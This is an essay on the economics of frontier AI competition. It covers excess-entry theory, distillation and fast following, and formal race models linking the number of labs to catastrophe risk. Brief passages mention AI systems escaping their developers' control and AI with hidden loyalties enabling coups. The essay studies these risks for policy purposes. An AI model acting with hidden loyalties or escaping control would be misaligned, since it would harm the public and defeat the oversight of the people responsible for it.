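He accepted that more compute helps in building the best system, especially when everyone uses the same approach. In a July announcement with the chip maker NVIDIA (2026), he said that his company had "research that is worthy of scaling up" and would increase its compute about tenfold. If he is right, the first stage of entry costs less, and an investor can wait for its results before paying for the next. The cost of turning a promising idea into a frontier model falls much less.

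### From following to leading

A leader has to pay for some failed experiments that a follower can skip. Two newcomers, OpenAI and Anthropic, overtook Google even though Google had invented the transformer and had ample money and computers, but leading cost much less then. Anthropic spent $0.4 billion on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Estimates of how far followers trail vary with the tests used. DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind on reasoning, while CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put it about eight months behind across a wider set of skills. In December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured a lag of 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. Amazon is far richer than Moonshot, so money does not seem to determine how closely a company follows.

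Whether a company six months behind counts as a racer depends on what would happen if the leader stopped. A follower that does its own research would catch up in about six months and then pull ahead. One that relies on the leader's published methods and answers would slow down as it caught up, because it would have less left to copy. Both followers could have the same measured lag. Even a copier puts commercial pressure on the leader, though, because the leader has to release something better before customers switch to the cheaper model.

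Fast following would become harder if leaders kept their best models private. Rivals could no longer train on the models' answers, a practice known as distillation, and they might not know what had become possible. Sutskever thought rivals learn this from a release even when it doesn't show them how to do it. Restrictions may already be having an effect. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese developers could slip up to nine months behind because of limits on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation. Secrecy would also make the lag harder to measure. CAISI compares publicly released models, so if a leader had a private model four months ahead of its public one, a measured lag of eight months would really be twelve.

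Followers would still benefit from cheaper chips and from whatever researchers published or took with them to new jobs. A leader that keeps a model private also gives up the revenue from it, which is difficult for a company with commitments as large as Anthropic's $895 billion. It could instead sell a weaker version and use the best one for its own research, in which case followers might match everything on sale and still be well behind.

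## The view that markets admit too many entrants

A new AI laboratory can cover its costs and still leave the economy poorer. Most of its revenue may come from customers who would otherwise have paid another developer, while its research adds to the industry's total costs. Economists call the gain an entrant takes from existing firms "business stealing".

In *Free entry and social inefficiency*, Mankiw and Whinston (1986) worked out when business stealing brings too many firms into a market, a result known as the excess-entry theorem. "Too many" means more than would maximise total welfare, which is the value buyers get from a product minus everything it costs to supply. The theorem is about wasted resources, not catastrophe, so a laboratory that might build something disastrous counts the same as one that never could, provided their costs and sales are equal.

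### The theorem

Mankiw and Whinston imagine many identical firms deciding whether to enter a market. Each entrant pays a fixed cost K, and the entrants then compete. A planner can limit how many enter but can't control what they charge or produce afterwards. If every firm sells the same product, three assumptions are enough to show that free entry brings in more firms than the planner would choose:

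- Total output rises as firms enter.
- Output per firm falls as firms enter, which is the business stealing.
- The price stays above marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit.

The proof asks what one more firm does to welfare:

change in welfare = entrant's profit + (price − marginal cost) × change in existing firms' output

Existing firms sell less when another enters, so the last term is negative. The entrant counts its revenue as a gain and ignores the profit its rivals lose. Under free entry, firms enter until profit falls to zero, which leaves only the negative term. The last firms to enter therefore lower welfare even though they cover their costs. If price equaled marginal cost, the term would be zero and free entry would produce the right number of firms.

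### Seven firms instead of three

Suppose demand is P = 1 − Q, an extra unit costs nothing to supply and each firm's fixed cost K is 1/64. In the Cournot model, each of n firms sells 1/(n + 1) units at a price of 1/(n + 1), so it earns 1/(n + 1)² before its fixed cost. Firms enter until these earnings fall to 1/64, which happens when there are seven firms.

The planner compares K with the value of the output that one more firm adds. That firm raises total output by roughly 1/(n + 1)², and buyers value each extra unit at the price, so the benefit is about 1/(n + 1)³. Welfare is highest when (n + 1)³ = 64, which gives three firms.

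| Firms | Price | Buyers' gain | Firms' total profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.234 | 0.359 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.281 | 0.141 | 0.422 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.320 | 0.098 | 0.418 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.383 | 0 | 0.383 |

Going from three firms to seven adds 0.063 in fixed costs. The extra output is worth only 0.023 to buyers, so welfare falls by 0.039. That is 7.8% of the 0.5 that the market could yield with no fixed costs and a free product. Buyers gain 0.102, but most of that is money the firms would otherwise have kept as profit. Someone who cares more about buyers than about shareholders could reasonably prefer seven firms.

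The fourth firm has an incentive to enter because it makes a profit of 0.024, but its entry lowers welfare by 0.004. Of the 0.20 units it sells, 0.15 replace sales by the other three firms.

In this example, a monopoly is worse than seven firms, so a planner who aimed for three firms and ended up with one would have done better not to restrict entry. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes a related case in which the leading developer keeps its model closed enough that no rival can enter profitably. A rule requiring more openness brings in a rival and lowers fees. In a calibrated example, the gain exceeds the cost of entry, though under other assumptions the cost can exceed the gain.

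The number of surplus firms is a poor guide to the waste. In markets that are larger relative to the fixed cost, Mankiw and Whinston find thirteen firms where five would be best, and twenty-six where eight would be, but the loss shrinks to 5.2% and then 3.8%. It disappears as fixed costs approach zero, provided that competition pushes the price towards marginal cost. Frontier AI has high research costs, so it is far from that limit.

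### When too few firms enter

Product variety can reverse the result. A firm that offers something new benefits buyers by more than it can charge them, which counteracts the effect of business stealing. Mankiw and Whinston cite one standard model in which the benefit of variety always outweighs business stealing and too few firms enter, but they also give examples where business stealing is the larger effect. The theory can't show which effect is larger without measurements of how different the products are.

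The number of firms must also be a whole number, so under the three assumptions free entry can fall short of the best number, but never by more than one firm. Suppose a monopolist would charge a high price, but two firms would undercut each other until the price equalled marginal cost. The second firm could never recover its fixed cost, so it stays out. When fixed costs are small, society loses up to 25% of the market's potential value as a result.

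The third exception is a spillover, where one firm's spending helps another. For example, rivals can use DeepSeek's published methods without paying for the research. If such help is large enough, an entrant may cause existing firms to produce more. In *Free entry versus socially optimal entry*, Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014) show that too few firms enter whenever entry raises rivals' output. They also extend the original theorem to firms whose unit costs fall somewhat as they grow, a case Mankiw and Whinston had ruled out.

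### Radio stations in American cities

Radio suits the theorem because a station costs about the same to run however many people listen. Stations sell their listeners' attention to advertisers, and a new station playing the same music as the others mostly takes listeners from them.

Berry and Waldfogel (1999), in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, made one of the first attempts to measure the waste. They compared advertising prices, station numbers and listening across 135 US metropolitan markets to estimate how audiences and revenue change as stations enter. They inferred what a station costs by assuming that the stations on air could cover their costs and that one more could not. They concluded that free entry cost stations and advertisers the equivalent of 45% of the industry's revenue.

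This figure leaves out the value of programming to listeners, who pay nothing. Berry and Waldfogel calculated that free entry would have been optimal if extra programming were worth about three times as much to listeners as the extra listeners were to advertisers. Advertisers paid 4.5 cents per listener-hour, according to the study's 1996 working paper, so the programming would have had to be worth around 14 cents an hour to listeners. An hour of radio may be worth at least that much.

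The 1999 model also treated all local stations as alike. Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2015), in *Optimal Product Variety in Radio Markets*, used data from 163 markets in 2001 and allowed for differences between formats such as country, rock and news. When they ran the old model on the new data, it again implied that about 74% of stations were surplus, meaning there were roughly four times as many as would be best. With formats included, the best number of local stations for the average market was 9.79, half the actual 19.58. The surplus was smaller in formats with few stations, such as oldies, where it was 14%.

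Berry and colleagues also made a rough check of whether the loss to listeners could justify the surplus stations. Removing those stations would have saved stations and advertisers $1.8 billion a year, but about 6 million people would have stopped listening to radio. Each of them would have had to value a year of radio at $299 to cancel out the saving, while a year of basic satellite radio cost about $174 in 2013. This makes some excess entry likely, though the comparison leaves out the reduced choice for people who would have kept listening.

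Variety does not necessarily fall in proportion to the number of owners. In *Do Mergers Increase Product Variety?*, Berry and Waldfogel (2001) found that the wave of radio mergers set off by a 1996 law reduced station entry but increased the number of formats relative to stations. An owner of two stations has a reason to keep them from competing for the same audience. An AI developer that sells a large model and a small one has a similar reason to make them useful for different things.

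### Racing for the same discovery

Firms can also duplicate each other before they have anything to sell. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race in which each firm invests at the start, a larger investment brings an earlier expected finish, and the first to finish takes the whole prize. With more rivals, each firm spends less, but the first success still tends to come sooner. Too many firms join the race, and each still spends more than would be best for society because it ignores how its effort reduces its rivals' chances.

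A simplified race shows why. Suppose a discovery is worth $10 billion, each attempt costs $2 billion, and each laboratory has an independent 50% chance of success. If several succeed, each is equally likely to have been first.

| Laboratories | Chance that someone succeeds | Each one's expected prize | Total gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $5.0bn | $3.0bn |
| 2 | 75% | $3.8bn | $3.5bn |
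| 3 | 88% | $2.9bn | $2.8bn |
| 4 | 94% | $2.3bn | $1.4bn |
| 5 | 97% | $1.9bn | −$0.3bn |

Two laboratories would be best, because the second might succeed where the first fails. But a third and a fourth still have reason to enter, since each can expect to win more than it spends. Tandon (1983), in *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, also accepts that some duplication is worthwhile under uncertainty, but warns that competition may produce too much of it.

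A second laboratory adds nothing if it uses the same method as the first and the two would succeed or fail together. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2017), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, argue that competition draws too much effort into the areas with the highest returns. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, find that competing firms may do research too fast and choose projects with too little risk of failure. On this reasoning, a laboratory such as Safe Superintelligence adds more if its ideas differ from everyone else's than if it trains another model of the usual kind.

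Because investors are willing to back long shots, the waste could be very large. In the earlier example of 300 laboratories competing for three places at the frontier, total spending would be $1.5 trillion. That equals the combined value of the places, so only users and others outside the race would gain on net.

Other models of research competition imply the opposite. In *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, Sah and Stiglitz describe conditions under which the total number of research projects is too low and does not depend on the number of firms. Frontier AI also differs from Loury's race because firms can still profit from coming second. Fast followers such as Z.ai and Moonshot give customers a cheaper product even when their research repeats others' work.

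### How much an AI entrant takes from rivals

The theorem's assumption about prices holds for the leading developers. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than five times what it spent on computing to serve customers. A rival that wins a customer from Anthropic therefore also takes a good deal of profit from it.

The best evidence on who loses sales to whom comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between AI models by changing one line of text. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks weekly sales there from February 2024 to October 2026. A frontier model typically lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period. About four fifths of the loss over the first year went to newer models from other developers. A tenth to a third went to the same developer's later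 models, depending on how closely that developer's models substitute for one another.

These figures probably overstate how much business a new laboratory takes from existing firms. Most of the newer models could have come from established rivals, since only three developers had more than 5% of paid revenue late in the main sample. OpenRouter's customers can also switch unusually easily. A model can lose share without losing sales, because the marketplace grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year. The median model still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than it had at the start. The theorem requires comparing existing firms' sales with what they would have sold if the entrant had stayed out, which nobody can observe directly.

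Some releases seem to bring in new demand. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) examined three releases on OpenRouter in early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly replaced Anthropic's previous model, but use of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew rapidly without a visible fall in the use of comparable models. Popular applications used several models at once, which suggests customers find them useful for different purposes. Fradkin's evidence covers only three months, and all three models came from large developers.

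Models differ more for some jobs than for others. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model's share of programming use halved in nine weeks, compared with 29 weeks for role-play, while its share of translation did not decline. Programming accounts for half of the marketplace's classified traffic, and its buyers move quickly to whatever works best. Another coding model of ordinary quality would therefore add little beyond its effect on prices. The case for entry would be stronger for a model that handled a neglected language well.

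Zhang and colleagues also compared business stealing with the benefit of a better model that users don't pay for. Business stealing was 0.74 times as large, which implies that developers invest too little in improving their models. The result holds rivals' strategies fixed and depends on assumptions about how buyers choose and how firms set prices. It also covers only improvements by developers already in the market. An entrant has to pay for a whole research programme before it can offer any improvement, so there could be too many developers even if the existing ones invest too little.

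### Lower prices and duplicated training

Zhang and colleagues found that quality-adjusted prices on OpenRouter fell by 71% a year. Nearly all of the decline came from new models that offered more for the money, since developers rarely cut the price of an existing model. The data do not show how much more slowly prices would have fallen with fewer developers.

Only part of what users gain from a price cut adds to total welfare. Suppose that users spend $100 billion a year on AI, and that an entrant causes prices to fall by 10% and use to rise by 10%. Users save $10 billion on what they already bought, but developers lose the same amount. The welfare gain comes from the extra use, which is worth about $9.5 billion to users. If serving costs are 27% of the original price, in line with the typical margin that Zhang and colleagues report, the extra use costs $2.7 billion to supply. The net gain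 is therefore about $6.8 billion a year, before subtracting the cost of the entrant's research.

An entrant that matched Anthropic's research computing in early 2026 would spend at least $9 billion a year, so on these assumptions it would reduce total welfare by more than $2 billion. If prices fell and use rose by 15% instead, the gain would be $9.8 billion, roughly enough to justify entry. A follower that spent $1 billion on research would clearly raise total welfare in either case. The calculation leaves out variety and shared discoveries, both of which favour entry, and it assumes that the other developers keep spending as before. If they cut their research when a rival arrives, as firms do in Loury's model, entry would duplicate less research.

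### Staff and chips

New laboratories recruit many of their researchers from existing ones, which need not be wasteful even though it resembles business stealing. If a laboratory already pays a researcher what their work is worth to it, a newcomer will offer more only if it expects to make better use of them. Competition may also raise every researcher's pay, but this wastes nothing because it only moves money from laboratories to researchers.

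Waste arises when the old employer loses work worth more than it was paying. Suppose a researcher's work is worth $30 million a year to a laboratory that pays $10 million, and a newcomer offers $15 million for work that would be worth $20 million to it. If the researcher moves, the researcher and the newcomer each gain $5 million and the old laboratory loses $20 million. The old laboratory could afford to match the offer, but it might refuse if matching it meant raising many other salaries. A departure can also break up a team whose members were more productive together.

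Moving can also be useful. A researcher may leave because their employer won't support an unusual idea, and they bring knowledge that the new laboratory would otherwise have to rediscover. Which effect is larger probably varies by hire. High pay should eventually attract more people into the field, but it can't quickly produce someone who has already run a frontier training project.

Chips raise the same problem when supply is tight. The high prices that Anthropic paid for short-notice compute in the third quarter of 2026 suggest that there was little spare capacity. In those conditions, most of an entrant's chips would otherwise be used by other customers. Over several years, though, higher prices encourage suppliers to build more. An entrant may even add to its rivals' supply, as SpaceX has done.

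### Charging firms to enter

Mankiw and Whinston suggest that an entry tax, such as a licence fee, could improve matters where entry is excessive. In the seven-firm example, the fee would have to be about 1.6 times the fixed cost to keep out the fourth firm. If frontier AI had the same proportions, a laboratory with $9 billion of annual research costs would face a fee of about $14 billion a year. A flat fee of that size would also drive out low-cost followers, which duplicate the least research and put pressure on the leaders' prices. These followers would pay less if the fee were based on research spending, but such a fee would also discourage existing developers from improving their models. Zhang and colleagues' estimates suggest that those developers already invest too little.

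## The view that each added competitor raises the danger

In the excess-entry theorem, the main harm from an extra firm is duplicated research. People who fear an AI catastrophe see a much larger harm. If the first company to build a very powerful system would gain far more than the second, every company has a reason to hurry and spend less on safety, and each new rival strengthens that reason. Several economists and philosophers have turned this argument into formal models. Most of the models support it, but in one the race is most dangerous with two competitors and becomes safer with a third or fourth.

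### A race that careful teams lose

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of such a race, in which several teams try to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team can therefore get ahead by being more capable or less careful. When μ is large, differences in capability usually outweigh anything a team could gain by dropping its precautions.

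A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

The simplest case is one where no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All n teams then choose the same s. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. The cost is an extra risk of ε if it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain and the cost are equal:

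s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, which gives s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams are completely safe. The number of teams affects only the harm a team expects from its own carelessness. In a field of ten, a team expects to lose nine times out of ten, and its carelessness does no harm when it loses.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1:

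| What each team knows | μ = 2, two teams | μ = 2, five teams | μ = 10, two teams | μ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams lower the risk in only one case, when skill matters greatly and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Frontier developers can test each other's released models, so they are probably closer to the case in the bottom row, where adding teams always raises the danger.

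The race in this model happens once and ends when someone builds the first AI. Real developers can still profit from coming second, so losing should be less bad for them than the model's highest level of enmity implies, at least until one of them expects the next release to decide the race permanently.

### The same resources split among more firms

In the 2013 model, the only drawback of precautions is that a team may fall behind its rivals. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI.

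They find that when the same total budget is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

There is also a critical number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but firms race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explained in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

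Suppose, for example, that AGI is worth $100 billion to the winner if there is no catastrophe, that a catastrophe costs every firm the equivalent of $100 billion, and that the chance of catastrophe is 60%. AGI then has an expected value of −$20 billion even for the winner. When four firms are already racing, a fifth expects to lose $60 billion if it stays out, but $52 billion if it joins and has a one in five chance of winning. Joining is therefore better unless its entry raises the chance of catastrophe by more than about seven percentage points.

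More resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but they reduce the risk of catastrophe when there are fewer firms than the critical number and increase it when there are more. An investor with $5 billion could therefore make the race safer by funding one of a few existing leaders, or more dangerous by founding another laboratory. Dziuda favours policies that limit the number of competitors and then support the ones that remain.

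The model cannot show which side of the critical number the industry is on. The Harris School of Public Policy article suggests that the model helps explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while investing heavily in it. That behaviour fits a market above the critical number, but it fits equally well if executives think AGI is worth the risk overall and would like the risk to be lower.

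A fixed pool of resources is a reasonable assumption for advanced chips and experienced researchers over a year or so, but a poor one for money, since investors can and do put new capital into new laboratories.

### What a month of delay is worth

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, instead assumes that every added laboratory brings its own compute. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its compute to spend on making models more capable. It spends 5% on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out all of them.

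The model measures danger as a hazard, the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a cumulative hazard of H means a probability of 1 − e⁻ᴴ. Slowing down usually reduces the total, because safety research has longer to make progress before the most powerful models exist. Five quantities determine whether a laboratory will accept the delay:

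- N is the number of laboratories.
- V is the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay would remove if everyone delayed.
- r is the cost of waiting a month for a payoff, which Gan sets at 0.25%.
- κ is the value of a head start. Each month's lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by eᵏ, with k equal to κ. Gan's value of 0.075 means that a year's lead multiplies the odds by 2.5.
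- π is the part of the industry's value that goes to the winner. If every surviving laboratory keeps B and the winner also receives a prize of Π, then π = Π ÷ (Π + NB).

Imagine that all the laboratories are level and one considers finishing a month later. In Gan's main version each laboratory is responsible for an equal part of the hazard, so the delay removes only V/N. The laboratory loses r by waiting. Its chance of winning, which was 1/N, also falls by about κ(N − 1)/N². Multiplying that by the prize and dividing by what the laboratory expected to have, B + Π/N, gives a proportional loss of κ(N − 1)π/N. It will accept the delay only if

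V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

or, multiplying both sides by N,

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan calls the right-hand side the hurdle. With three laboratories and a π of 0.5, it is 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month. If a common rule delayed every laboratory equally, none of their odds of winning would change, and together they would count the whole reduction in hazard. They would then accept any delay with a V of at least r, which is 0.25%. Racing laboratories therefore refuse months of delay that would benefit all of them.

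An extra laboratory raises the hurdle in two ways. Each laboratory then accounts for a smaller fraction of the hazard, so it ignores more of the harm its speed causes. Each also has one more rival to take the prize from. The winner's share of the total value, π, falls as the number of laboratories, N, rises, but (N − 1)π still increases.

### Two, three and four laboratories

In Gan's calibration, V is larger when research is faster. Laboratories speed up until V reaches the hurdle, so a higher hurdle makes the race faster.

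| | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four laboratories | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The third laboratory adds 22 percentage points to the risk and the fourth adds six. A fifth adds nothing, because four laboratories already put everything except their safety budget into capability research. If these figures are roughly right, keeping out a fourth or fifth laboratory lowers the risk much less than keeping out a third. The industry had five companies with frontier-scale compute by late 2025.

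The number of competitors also matters less than the value of a head start. With three laboratories, halving that value lowers the risk to 49%, a slightly larger reduction than removing one laboratory would bring. If a head start had no effect on who won, the risk would be 12%.

The common rule in the table is close to a halt, since it gives capability research only about 1/1,700 of the compute. When Gan limits a rule to adding twelve months at most, the risk falls only to 47%. Requiring more safety work without limiting speed lowers the risk less than one might expect. If every laboratory had to spend 25% of its compute on safety, racing laboratories would put the remaining 75% into capability research and the risk would be 54%. The White House accord of September 2026, which requires safety audits but does not limit speed, does not change the hurdle.

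If every laboratory shared its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and the number of competitors would no longer affect the pace of development. In practice, open releases come months late and are incomplete, so laboratories that publish can still race.

### When one laboratory slows down alone

To test whether a cautious laboratory can set an example, Gan holds one of three laboratories to the near-halt in research that the common rule requires. The other two cut their research from 50% of compute to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound all three. Milder restraint by one laboratory does no better. If it cuts its research to 10% of compute, the risk is 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

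Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, and think that competitors should slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to doing so. In Gan's model, whether rivals slow down when one laboratory slows slightly depends on the number of laboratories, N. They do so only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each laboratory keeps without winning. With two laboratories that threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down too. With three the prize must be more than three times as large, and with four more than eight times. Below those levels the rivals would rather speed up. Gan's prize is exactly three times as large, so if there were a fourth laboratory, a small slowdown by one would make the others speed up unless they were already going as fast as they could.

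Restraint by one company is easier to arrange than a rule for everyone, but in this model its effect on rivals weakens as the field grows. That may be a better reason to worry about the number of competitors than the six extra points of risk from a fourth laboratory.

### Inputs from a scenario

The probabilities in Gan's table depend on assumed values and are not forecasts. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios. Gan assumed that three racing laboratories would spend half their compute on capability research, then chose κ to produce that share. The row for three laboratories is therefore an input, and the model calculates only how the results change when a laboratory leaves or joins.

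With a lower estimate of the danger, racing appears to add much less risk. When Gan sets the risk at full speed to 25%, the hurdle for three laboratories falls to 1.7% a month and a common rule reduces the risk from 25% to 3.8%. The gap between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. With the same inputs, the hurdle formula gives about 1.1% for two laboratories and 2.2% for four, so the hurdle still rises with each competitor.

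If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, what laboratories lose by waiting and their tendency to ignore harm to others are enough to make three of them exceed the assumed pace, even with no prize for being first. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of 5% to 10%. Those estimates don't assume a race at full speed, so they should be lower than the model's figure, but they are low enough to make it unclear how much the prize matters. The assumption about pace also fails if the period lasts less than about 13 months, because each month spent with dangerous models then carries so much risk that getting through the period quickly has some value in itself.

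The assumption about compute matters less than a new laboratory's effect on incentives. Suppose a fourth laboratory gets its chips from the other three, leaving each with a quarter less than before. Under Gan's equations, four laboratories at maximum effort would then need 16.1 months rather than 14.6. They would still finish sooner than three laboratories with the original amount, and the risk would be between 75% and 81%.

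### Whether each laboratory adds its own risk

Gan's main version assumes that, at a given pace of research, four laboratories together pose no more physical danger than three, because each one's share of the hazard shrinks when another enters. This assumption isolates a new competitor's effect on incentives, but it is hard to defend as a description of four separate companies, each training systems that might escape its control.

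Gan also tries the alternative, in which each laboratory keeps the hazard it had in the three-laboratory race and a fourth adds its own. Each laboratory then takes the same amount of its own hazard into account however many rivals it has. The hurdle is 7.5% a month for two laboratories, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Each laboratory therefore races hardest when there are three, and no harder when there are five than when there are two. But five laboratories racing at the same pace as two produce two and a half times as much hazard. In Gan's calculations, total risk still rises with each added laboratory, up to the fifth.

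In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) took a more favourable view of large fields a year before the joint paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. In the model, each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on a technology, and looser restrictions make it stronger. The chance of catastrophe depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. The danger is lowest with one developer, highest with two, and falls as more join after that.

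The risk can fall as players are added because a player who moves ahead bears the same loss from a catastrophe however many rivals it has, while its expected reward shrinks, since a small advantage is less likely to beat nine rivals than one. In Polborn's numerical example, where the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe and a small advantage counts for a lot, the formula gives a 42% risk with two players, 35% with four and 21% with ten. These figures describe the safest stable outcome. There is always another stable outcome in which every player abandons restraint, because holding back achieves nothing if a rival has already gone as far as possible.

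Polborn's condition and the second version of Gan's model contain the same expression for the pressure that the prize creates:

(1 − 1/N) × R ÷ (R + N)

Here R is the prize divided by what a surviving firm has without it. Polborn's result requires R to be at most 1, while Gan uses an R of 3.

| Competitors | R = 1 | R = 3 | R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
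| 4 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

The larger the prize, the more competitors it takes before the pressure on each starts to ease. Polborn thinks an R of 1 is already generous, because at that level a player would accept an even chance of winning the prize or causing the catastrophe. The argument is persuasive for a person whose life is at stake, but a company that considers only its own value may judge differently.

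R also varies between companies. Google would still have a very profitable business if another firm won the race, so its R is probably modest. A laboratory with no product has almost nothing except its chance at the prize. In Polborn's model, the most eager player sets the pace for everyone, since the others have no reason to be more careful than that player. Suppose two players, each with an R of 0.1, face a 42% risk. A third player with the same R would reduce the risk to 39%, but one with an R of 0.3 would raise it to 65%. A newcomer with little to lose could therefore make the race more dangerous even where an extra player would otherwise reduce the risk.

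### Rivals that are far behind

All of these models except the 2013 one assume that laboratories start in equal positions, but most newcomers are behind. These newcomers count as extra competitors only if a leader would go slower without them.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, an added competitor usually doesn't raise the danger when teams know each other's capabilities. The leading team's safety equals its lead over the second-placed team divided by enmity, and teams further back have no effect. If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. A newcomer in third place leaves that unchanged, but one that takes second place and halves the lead lowers it to 0.2. More teams still raise the average risk in this version because they make a close second more likely.

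Gan's contest gives followers more influence, because a late finisher can still win the prize. With one leader, one follower, and Gan's values for κ and the prize, the leader gains 93% as much from finishing a month earlier when its rival is three months behind as when its rival is level. The figure is 84% for a six-month lag and 34% for a two-year lag. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best models in December 2026, so by this measure Moonshot puts almost as much pressure on the leader as a level rival would. If a head start were worth twice as much, the figure for a six-month lag would fall from 84% to 66%. A very large advantage from being first makes level rivals race harder but gives a leader less reason to care about distant ones. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, likewise find that a leader gains less from pushing on when its rival is stuck far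 behind.

These lags are differences in when each company would finish the race, and gaps on today's tests may predict them poorly. A follower that mostly copies the leader, and would stall if the leader paused, gives the leader little reason to hurry. Safe Superintelligence has no public model, so the leaders can't easily tell whether they are ahead of it.

A distant follower can also be dangerous without affecting anyone else's pace. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human participants in a simulated race developed less safely when they were behind. If real companies behave this way, a follower could reach a dangerous capability six months after the leader, with fewer precautions, and cause the catastrophe that the leader avoided.

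## The view that more competitors make AI safer or fairer

In the racing models, a new laboratory is mainly one more rival to outrun. People who welcome new laboratories think rivals can also restrain one another, and many of today's developers began with some version of that belief. Supporters of new laboratories make three separate arguments: a single company with very capable AI could become too powerful, a careful newcomer could improve how other developers behave, and customers and outside researchers are better off with more models to choose from.

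### Rivals as a check on power

OpenAI began as a response to Google. Elon Musk, one of its founders, testified during a 2026 trial over the company's history that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent in AI, and that "there was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

OpenAI's other founders later applied the same reasoning to Musk. In 2017 he wanted majority ownership and initial control of a planned for-profit company, and to be its chief executive. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman objected in an email that OpenAI (2024) later published. They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create "an AGI dictatorship", and they thought Musk's terms would let Musk create one too. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, testified that the founders felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman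 takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how a small group might use AI to seize power. Someone who attempts a coup today needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking could do much of these people's work, and their loyalty to one leader might be hard to detect. Rival developers help most by keeping a few people from having exclusive access to such systems. Davidson and colleagues also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which should limit the damage from a hidden loyalty in one company's model. Having more developers would help less against a head of state who could command all of them.

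*The Future Worth Building Is Human*, a July 2026 essay by Thinking Machines Lab, argues that governments and companies have a reason to care what people need because they depend on people's work. That reason weakens if AI does most valuable work by itself. The company also warns that any single place where AI gets its values becomes "a locus of power to be captured". Competition would give people a choice of values, but if AI replaces workers, having ten companies sell it instead of one would give those workers little more bargaining power.

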